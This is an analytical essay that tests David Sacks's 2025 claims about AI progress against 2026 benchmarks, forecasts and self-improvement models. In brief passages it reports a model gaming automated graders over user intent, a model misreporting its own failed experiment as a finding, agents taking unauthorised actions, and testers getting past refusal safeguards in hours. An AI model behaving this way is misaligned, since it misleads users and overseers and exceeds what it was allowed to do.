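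Two months later, Anthropic's newest models led in several fields at once. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports these launch scores for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards:

| Test | Anthropic | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
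| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

Fable 5.2 also scored 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, more than double the scores of Astra and Fable 5.1. Anthropic said the model beat most AI systems built for robots and that its skill extended to tasks it had never explicitly trained on. A general model beating purpose-built ones is the opposite of specialisation, but Anthropic was promoting its own product, so independent testers would need to confirm the comparison.

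OpenAI responded within weeks with its own claims. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task, and passed legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate. The comparison on professional work wasn't quite even, because Astra was scored on all 122 tasks and Fable on only 113. The cost difference shows a kind of specialisation that Sacks barely mentioned, in which companies sell models of similar ability at very different prices.

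The leading models of 2026 thus had different strengths, but each performed well in every field. Sacks was right if he meant that every company led in some fields. If he meant that models were coming to specialize, as companies do in a mature industry, the evidence is against him.

### What a small gap can show

The relation between the gap and the lag is simple enough to write down. Suppose every developer improves at a steady r points a year, and a follower needs L years to reach the level the leader has now. After t years, a leader that started at C₀ has

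C₀ + rt

points, and the follower has what the leader had L years earlier:

C₀ + r(t − L)

Subtracting one from the other gives

gap = r × L

At 15 points a year and a lag of three months, the gap between two companies is 15 × 0.25, or 3.75 points. It doesn't depend on the starting level or the date. With the leader at 150 points, the gap would be 3.75 points whether AGI lay at 165, one year away, or at 300, ten years away.

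Real progress is less steady than this formula assumes. By the formula, a lag of four months should mean a gap of 5 points, but Epoch's average for open-weight models was 8. One likely reason is that developers release models at intervals. If a company released a model every six months, each three months behind on the day of release, it would be nine months behind just before the next release. Its average lag would be six months, and its average gap 7.5 points. A burst of progress by the leaders would also widen the gap.

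Whether the companies seem to be converging also depends on the scale. If time horizons doubled every four months, a leader three months ahead would always have a horizon about 1.7 times as long as the follower's. A lead of an hour against 36 minutes would become 100 hours against 60 a little over two years later. The leader would seem to pull away when measured in hours but stay level with the follower on the ECI, although the lag was three months throughout.

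GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were tied at the top of the ECI in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The tie did not show this, because the two models could have been just as close if both had met the standard.

Clustering could count against an early AGI if the leaders had run into an obstacle they couldn't pass, because followers would then catch up with them. A reader in August 2025 could reasonably have suspected this. The way to distinguish it from a close race is to check whether the leaders are still improving, and GPT-5 was on trend. The best ECI score then rose another 11 points by June 2026, as the data above show.

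### Could the cluster come apart?

Sacks's remark that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid takeoff is nearly right if read literally, because rivals would have trouble overtaking a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself. But he used the point to reject forecasts about the future, and close competition before a takeoff is weak evidence of what would happen during one.

Suppose, for example, that the leader is three months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make its research ten times faster. The follower continues at the old pace of 15 points a year until it reaches the same level three months later. In that time the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress. In the scores below, zero is the level at which the speed-up begins.

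| Months after the speed-up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 12.5 | −2.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | −1.25 | 26.25 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 0 | 37.5 |

On the first day the companies look as closely matched as any two in 2025. Three months later the gap is ten times as large, and bigger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the follower's research then becomes ten times faster as well, the gap stays at 37.5 points, because r is now 150 points a year and L is still a quarter of a year. The follower is never more than three months behind, but three months of progress is now worth ten times as many points.

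Frequent changes of leader before the speed-up wouldn't prevent this. They would only make it hard to predict who benefits, since the winner might be whichever company was a few weeks ahead when the speed-up began.

These figures are close to the worst case for Sacks because they leave out several things that would help the follower. First, the follower would have useful AI too. Research is unlikely to become ten times faster as soon as a model crosses some threshold, and a model three months older would probably give much of the same benefit. If the follower's research ran eight times faster while the leader's ran ten times faster, the gap after three months would be about 11 points instead of 37.5.

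Shared hardware would also hold the leader back. AI can write code quickly, but experiments have to run on chips, which rival companies buy from the same few suppliers. If f is the share of research time that AI can make ten times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/10)

If half the time goes on waiting for experiments, f is 0.5, research overall becomes only 1.8 times faster, and the gap after three months would be about 7 points. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this gives it a capability lead of about seven months. So even a tenfold advantage in something as important as chips has produced a lead of less than a year. The comparison is rough because having ten times the chips is different from working ten times as fast, and Chinese developers have also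 learned from American ones.

Companies copy one another by reading rivals' papers, studying their products, and sometimes training their own models on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Staff who change employers also know which experiments worked and which failed. Meta's rise of 21 points in a year shows how fast a company with enough money and a new team can recover. If a follower could close half of the 37.5-point gap by copying, about 19 points would remain.

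Together, copying and a shortage of chips could completely hide a speed-up in research. In the example where half the research time is spent waiting for experiments, the gap was 7 points. If copying halves that gap, it falls to about 3.4 points, slightly less than before the leader's research accelerated. The leading models could therefore cluster whether or not research had accelerated, so other evidence is needed to tell whether AI had begun to speed it up.

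Rivals also tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain hard problems. Anthropic posted its own disproof, dated 16 October, and Zvi commented, "When results are ready to be found, they will be found." If AI research works the same way, several companies might, within weeks of one another, make the discovery that starts a takeoff.

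Copying would become harder in a takeoff, though. A follower can't distil a model that the leader keeps to itself, and a company whose AI was doing its research would have a good reason not to sell it. Engineers who changed jobs would also bring less useful knowledge. If the leader's research sped up tenfold, an engineer who took three months to move to a rival would arrive with ideas that were out of date by what had previously been 30 months of progress. The leader might still have to sell its best model to pay for more chips, which would let rivals study it.

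The example shows that whether a takeoff would leave one company alone in front depends on how much AI speeds up research and how well rivals can keep up. Test scores from 2025 are little evidence about either. If the companies copy each other heavily and chips are scarce, they might stay together all the way to superintelligence.

### Concentration, speed and caution

Close competition supports the part of Sacks's post about power. No company in 2025 had a capability that its rivals couldn't match within months. A government that wanted to censor AI would have had to win over several firms instead of one, and customers who disliked one supplier could go to another. This was still true in late 2026, though there were fewer companies at the top. Sacks deserves credit for having warned that the market might shrink to a few players.

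Test scores are only a partial measure of power, since a company may have more chips, money or customers than a rival with an equally good model. Some people also regard the spread of capability as a danger. Zvi was glad that American firms had a large lead, and wrote in *AI #197*, when discussing new ways for AI to break encryption, that some consequences might be terrifying without it. Transformer similarly argues that the seven-month lead over China gives American companies and officials time to strengthen their defences before others get the same abilities. Sacks wanted America to stay ahead of China, so he might have agreed. But if a seven-month lead protects people, a four-month lag for models that anyone can download has risks as well as benefits.

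Rivalry may also bring AGI closer, because a company that might lose its lead within weeks has to keep spending, while one with no competitors could take its time and keep more of its profits. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and released Neon the following month. But frequent releases don't always mean fast progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) described Neon as a small gain in intelligence over Carbon, at a lower cost. Epoch thought pressure from Anthropic had left OpenAI too little time to build GPT-5 on a larger model. Rivals also divide the available chips and duplicate one another's work. On balance, competition probably hastens AGI because it attracts investment, but nobody has measured by how much.

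The effect on caution is easier to see. By the formula above, a leader three months ahead would lose its whole lead if it stopped for three months to test a dangerous model. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 to the public. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute judged GPT-5.5 the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks, and it seemed about as good as Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack.

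OpenAI relied on safeguards that made the public version refuse dangerous requests. The institute's experts had found a way around them in only six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. The safeguards may have been good enough, and Transformer didn't claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. Still, Anthropic's restraint protected the public less once a rival was offering a similar model to everyone.

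One case isn't enough to show that rivalry makes companies careless, and some companies have held back despite it. Moonshot limited the hacking ability of its own open model, and in late 2026 Amodei described safety measures that Anthropic had adopted on its own. Moonshot was behind the leaders, so it gave up less by holding back than OpenAI or Anthropic would have.

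## What did the models released after August 2025 show?

For a year after GPT-5, the best models kept improving at about the usual rate on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and in November 2026 they moved ahead of that pace. They also came to need much less prompting than Sacks had described, although people still had to check most of their work.

### The rate of progress

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the current pace to April 2024, when the best score on the index began to grow 90% faster. The table compares record scores since GPT-5 with a line that starts at GPT-5's score and rises 15 points a year.

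| Model | Released | ECI | Line from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 166 or 167 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 169 |

Both figures Epoch has published for Astra put the model on the line or slightly above it, so GPT-5 was not the start of a plateau. Claude Fable 5.2 was five points above the line, or about four months ahead of schedule. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 beat the trend that held before Astra.

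It is too early to call this a new acceleration, because Fable 5.2 came out less than ten weeks after Astra and some of the jump may come from Epoch's recalculations. Epoch scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in September, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier *Epoch Brief*, listed the same model at 166 by October. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out only eight days after Fable 5.2 and tied with it, so the high score was probably more than one model's good luck.

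By November the index also showed no sign of the slowdown that *METR time horizons now 10x/year* had predicted for 2026 or 2027, once post-training became expensive. The prediction could still prove right in 2027, but more than a year of results have contradicted the view that GPT-5 showed progress was already running out.

### Time horizons at the edge of the test

METR's time horizons also kept rising. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these estimates from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column shows time horizons at an 80% chance of success instead of 50%.

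| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5's had been about three and a half hours, so time horizons had doubled at least twice in roughly eight months, or every four months or faster. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, they had doubled every 148 days.

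METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It wrote in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less and that it had to build much longer ones. Opus 4.6 had already come close to the limit, which is why the top of its interval is more than eleven times the bottom. When Metavert checked on 6 October, METR's log showed no update since 8 May, so the chart can't show whether the autumn's models continued the trend.

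This also leaves an earlier extrapolation unsettled. At METR's fastest fitted rate, models would reach a time horizon of 160 hours, or one month of work, in December 2026. If the horizon instead doubled every four months from 16 hours in April 2026, they would reach it around May 2027. METR would need a new set of tasks to tell which projection is more accurate.

The 80% column matters more for Sacks's argument about checking. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4 times as long but the 80% horizon only 1.4 times. The intervals overlap so much that this may be noise, and METR regards the two trends as very similar over longer periods. But METR's curve shows what the difference would mean if it were real. Write h for the 50% horizon and t for the 80% horizon. Setting the chance of success to 80% gives

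(t/h)^β = 1/4

With h = 720 minutes and t = 70 minutes, β is about 0.59, which gives a shallow curve. For 95% success, the right-hand side becomes 1/19 and the task length falls to about five minutes. So a model with a 12-hour horizon might meet the reliability standard many employers would want only on tasks that take a person a few minutes. The five-minute figure is rough because METR has too few very short tasks to measure high reliability well.

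METR says its task times measure how long the work takes someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, rather than an employee who knows it. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### Unfamiliar games and open problems

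Models improved fastest on tests that had seemed hardest for them. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a model into game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the environments. According to the foundation, the best verified score at release was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

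The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and is the fairest for comparing different companies' models. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model as it works. The 37-point difference shows how much a model's performance can depend on the software around it. This partly supports Sacks's view that models need people's help, but engineers can build such software once and use it for many tasks, which is much less work than directing each task by hand.

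*Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions. Other games gave similar results, however. Mantell and Stewart reported that, in six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

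The best model scored about 5% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, but that GPT-5.5 later reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. Astra scored 98% in September, leaving the test little room to measure further progress.

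The early and late scores aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections can't explain the rise. Even if 42% of the original questions had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5% overall would have scored less than 9% on the rest.

By the autumn, companies were announcing proofs of famous open problems. Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof. Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic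 had then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Both results have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. This is a strong check on the reasoning, but experts still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI also chose the people who reviewed its proof, so confirmation by outsiders matters. If the proofs hold up, AI solved problems in late 2026 that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. That would make AI superhuman in parts of mathematics, but AGI would also have to match people in most other intellectual work.

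### How much prompting they needed

Sacks had described people repeatedly prompting a model and checking its output. By late 2026, the part about repeated prompting no longer applied to some large projects.

According to Anthropic's launch claims, reported by Hindustan Times, an engineer at the company asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting with an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (copies that each handle part of a job) for eight days without a break. They produced a system that starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, login screen, installer and permanent file storage. Anthropic was demonstrating its own product, and a working prototype can still be far from a system people would trust with their files.

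AI agents also rewrote Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, in the language Rust. The project came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Rewriting is a favourable case for AI because the agents can work from the old program and check the new one against it. Even so, a job of that size would normally take a team many months.

Epoch provided an example from outside the companies that sell the best models. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 autonomously worked out how to attack six versions of Firefox by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. This cost about $1,000 per version.

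One would expect agents to manage long unattended work first in programming and hacking, because they can run a program and see whether it works. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Fable 5.2, tried jobs with results that are harder to check. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking the model to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It then read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues.

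Mollick wrote that he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan at the end of a semester. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them enough in return. He thought he could make a real attempt at running the business with a few hours of human work a week, far less supervision than Sacks described but well above 20 minutes a month.

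Mollick also asked Fable to find and answer an unsolved question in entrepreneurship research. It estimated that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick spent less than an hour on a project he thought would have taken months of human work, and he rated the design above what he would expect of second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model added new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. He had told it to register its methods publicly in advance, but it did not, and it wrote some of its plans after earlier results were in.

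### How much checking they needed

Mollick acknowledged that no human had fully checked the paper's results. The need for human checking is the half of Sacks's description that held up better. A person who once wrote 20 prompts may now write one, but someone still has to decide whether the finished work is good enough.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, and marked the results against the standards Epoch sets for its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and presented those failures as a key finding about the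 models it was studying.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in Hong's November test, so Epoch still could not hand the work over to the best models, despite their large gain on the ECI.

Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating these jobs, since the remaining requirements may be the hardest. But automation could still be near. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability, the chance that it meets all ten is that probability raised to the tenth power.

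| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements aren't independent, but the general pattern is likely to hold. A model can improve for a long time without producing acceptable work, and then become useful with fairly little further progress. This has already happened with one of Epoch's tasks, basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

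Companies' own results also show that models were unreliable on professional work. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once. A finance department that couldn't tell which answers were wrong would have to check them all.

Greater intelligence did not always make models easier to direct. Zvi found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but was poor at working out what the user wanted. He also thought it was very good at producing what an automated grader would reward, whether or not the user wanted it. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its new models pleasant to work with. In December Zvi was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, an older model.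 *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance, so a high score is weaker evidence of how a model would perform in the rest of the economy.

### From more code to more products

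If people still have to decide what to build and check whether it works, AI should increase the amount of code faster than the number of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found this pattern in research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no corresponding increase. Some of the extra code may have improved existing products in ways that a count of releases misses. Still, the study supports Sacks's remark that the economic gains would take a while.

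Sacks also called predictions of mass job loss overhyped, and so far the evidence mostly supports him. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen wrote in August 2026 that they saw no widespread displacement of workers. That month McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but that the share of companies seeing any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%. The main exception is young workers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Other causes may account for part of that gap, but if companies were giving junior work to AI, job losses would probably appear in this group first. The most alarming forecast that Sacks disputed in May 2025 was that half of white-collar jobs could vanish within two years,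 a period that ends in May 2027.

### Whose objectives?

Sacks's claim that models were "at zero" in setting their own objectives is harder to test, because he could have meant several things. If he meant "objective function" in the technical sense, he is still right, since developers choose what to reward in training even when AI helps with the scoring.

If Sacks meant that people have to break a job into steps, he is now wrong. Mollick asked for $20,000, and Fable chose the product, the customers and the sources of information. It also chose the question in the research project. The engineer who asked for an operating system didn't assign work to a thousand subagents. Models now set many intermediate goals for themselves and can pursue them for days.

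But in each case a person chose the goal. Mollick wanted a business and an academic paper, and Anthropic wanted a demonstration. Eight days of unsupervised work is evidence that a model can plan and keep working, but not that it can decide what is worth doing. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Sacks had in mind because the model has to discover the goal of each game, though the designers still set that goal.

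AI agents also took actions in 2026 that nobody had authorised. When an agent breaks a rule to finish its task, that is a good reason to supervise it more closely, but the agent has not necessarily adopted a new goal. The same applies to the behaviour Zvi complained about in Astra. A model that satisfies the grader instead of the user departs from the user's aim, but it does so because training rewarded it for high marks.

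Sacks's statement remains roughly true if it concerns ultimate goals, but most definitions of AGI don't require a machine to choose its own. Most employees work toward goals that someone else set, and nobody doubts their intelligence for it. A system that could do any office job would be AGI by the usual standard even if it acted only on request. Sacks's point about the need for checking is stronger, because a worker whose every result needs correction can't replace a competent person.

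### Has AGI arrived?

A few people came close to saying that AGI had arrived in the autumn of 2026. Mollick said "almost", defining AGI as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. Even within those limits he saw important weaknesses, so he called it "Jagged AGI". When he asked Fable to recreate a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, he found no major errors in the scholarship. But the first version was so dull that he told the model to start again, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but hadn't identified any of them on its own.

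Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". The mathematical results make that plausible, but calculators surpassed people at arithmetic long ago, and AGI depends on the number of such domains. OpenAI had said that the earlier GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. That was true only when the model ran in the harness with OpenAI's own features, and the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The foundation's caution matters because it designed the test to find abilities that people have and AI lacks.

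Gary Marcus also disputed that Astra was AGI, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported in September. He had complained that GPT-5 failed when a familiar problem changed slightly. Astra made a subtler mistake at Epoch when it misread its own failed experiment, but the mistake shows the same lack of ordinary judgement. A competent researcher who saw 22% of runs return nothing would have checked the settings first.

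AGI, defined here as AI that matches people across most intellectual work, had not arrived by early December 2026, so people who expected no AGI within a year of GPT-5 were right. Jack Clark had said that powerful AI could be buildable by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, the models on sale did not yet meet that description, although a company might have had something better in its laboratory.

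Forecasts for the following years vary enormously:

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that could automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| *METR time horizons now 10x/year* | February 2026 | AGI | Median about three years away |
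| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 |

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The two Metaculus forecasts are from the same month, but their dates are four years apart because the second question requires more of an AI, including skill with a robot. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is stricter still, requiring an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Under that definition, weakness in a single profession would delay AGI.

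The institute's experts were also more doubtful than the 2050 date suggests, because 2050 is their median only if most of their panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. They gave that an 80% chance, and half of that is a 40% chance by 2050. This estimate is rough because the 80% and the 2050 date are each medians across many people, but the experts evidently thought that AGI in this demanding sense would probably not arrive by 2050.

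Sacks could cite these forecasters as credible support. But they made their forecasts before Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the announced proofs and the November models, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The AI Futures Project made its forecast after most of those developments, but its members have moved their predicted dates by years in both directions since 2025. A reader who doesn't completely trust either group could reasonably think AGI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2030 and still expect to be checking an AI's work in 2027.

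## Did AI begin to speed up its own development?

In August 2025 Sacks said that AI was not in "a loop of recursive self improvement". He was right at the time, by any demanding definition of that phrase. By late 2026 AI was doing much of the research work at Anthropic and OpenAI and had probably made it faster, but nobody had shown that the speed-up could keep itself going.

### Three meanings of the loop

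People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that some writers apply it to any feedback in which AI models help build better ones, while others reserve it for feedback so strong that each doubling of capability comes sooner than the last. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only for AI that improves itself with no people involved. Whitfill and Cunningham prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies hired nobody and added no chips.

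| Meaning of the loop | August 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps with AI research | Yes, a little | Yes, a great deal |
| Progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips | No sign of it | Probably not yet |
| AI builds its successor without people | No | No |

Sacks was talking about a rapid takeoff, which requires at least self-sustaining acceleration. He almost certainly was not denying that AI helped develop AI at all, since programmers at AI companies were already using it.

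### When a loop keeps itself going

Better AI can do more research, but research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Forecasters summarise how much harder with r, the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software capability here means how much useful AI work a company can get from a fixed stock of chips. If r is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple their cumulative effort to double software capability.

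Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling software capability doubles the research it does each month on the same chips. To double capability, the research total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but AI that is twice as productive does the work. So

time for one doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

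Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1, though AI keeps improving in both cases. The table shows how long ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, would take if the first took six months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 27 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
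| 2.0 | 0.71 times | 1.7 years |

Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to a rapid takeoff. At r = 1.2, the thousandfold gain takes about three years, and it would fit into one year only if the first doubling took less than two months. Whatever the value of r, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before.

The calculation assumes that AI does everything, including deciding what to study, that r stays the same as research advances, and that experiments never have to wait for chips. Those assumptions all favour the loop. It also assumes a fixed stock of chips, which works against the loop because companies keep buying more.

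### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from history. When progress and effort both grow steadily,

r = log(yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency) / log(yearly growth in research effort)

where algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, took both efficiency and effort to be tripling every year. That makes r equal to 1, exactly on the line between acceleration and slowdown.

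Their threefold figure for efficiency comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied pre-training. They also cite Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimates for pre-training are lower, and work by Whitfill and by Ho that covers all stages of development and gives higher ones. If research effort triples yearly in every case, the estimates imply these values:

| Estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
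|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 3.3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 1.15 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.00 | The same |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.92 times |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 2.10 | 0.70 times |

The published evidence is therefore compatible with both a feedback loop that soon dies out and one that accelerates sharply. The growth in research effort is also uncertain. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and if total research effort only doubled each year, Ho's threefold gain in efficiency would imply an r of about 1.6.

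Gundlach's finding that efficiency grew faster for large models is a particular problem for the self-improvement loop. Many of the algorithms discovered in recent years help only when a company trains with more computing power. If that is generally true, automated researchers could design excellent algorithms and still have to wait for new chips to benefit from them. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because those were the models companies were paying to build. If chips were scarce, researchers might look for algorithms that don't need more computing power.

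### Scarce chips and remaining human work

Companies also need chips for the research itself. An estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. A simple way to allow for this is to let s be the share of research effort that comes from researchers' work, human or automated, with the rest coming from experiments on a fixed number of chips. The formula becomes

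time for one doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(1/r − s)

and the loop sustains itself only if r × s is greater than 1. If s is one half, an r of 1.2 is no longer enough, because each doubling takes 26% longer than the last. The loop then needs an r above 2, which only Ho's estimate from 2026 reaches, and only just. Researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If that is a fair guide to s, the loop needs an r above 3, higher than any of the estimates.

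The share might not stay fixed, though. An AI that designed better experiments could learn more from each chip, which would raise s. If chips and ideas can't replace each other, s would instead fall toward zero as automated researchers waited for the same chips. How far one can replace the other is probably the most important unknown in the argument. Whitfill and his colleague Cheryl Wu tried to measure it, but their results were inconclusive.

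The work that people must still do also limits how fast research can go. If they must do a tenth of it, research can never run more than ten times as fast as before. Some tasks also have limits of their own. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of model training until another part limits progress.

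Money could ease the limit on chips. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more computing power, and this is already happening at individual companies. But data centres take time to build, and local opposition can stop them. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects after such opposition.

### August 2025

When Sacks spoke, the best direct evidence supported him. METR had found no speed-up from AI tools in an experiment with experienced programmers, and its evaluation of GPT-5 had concluded that automated research posed little near-term danger. Later evidence also supports him. Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1% of its AI research as late as February 2026, and the share is unlikely to have been higher six months earlier. Sacks used neither METR finding and relied instead on the small gaps between companies.

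In August METR also published a pilot survey on whether the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. They agreed with Sacks that acceleration was not the most likely outcome, but they didn't dismiss it.

### How much of the work AI now does

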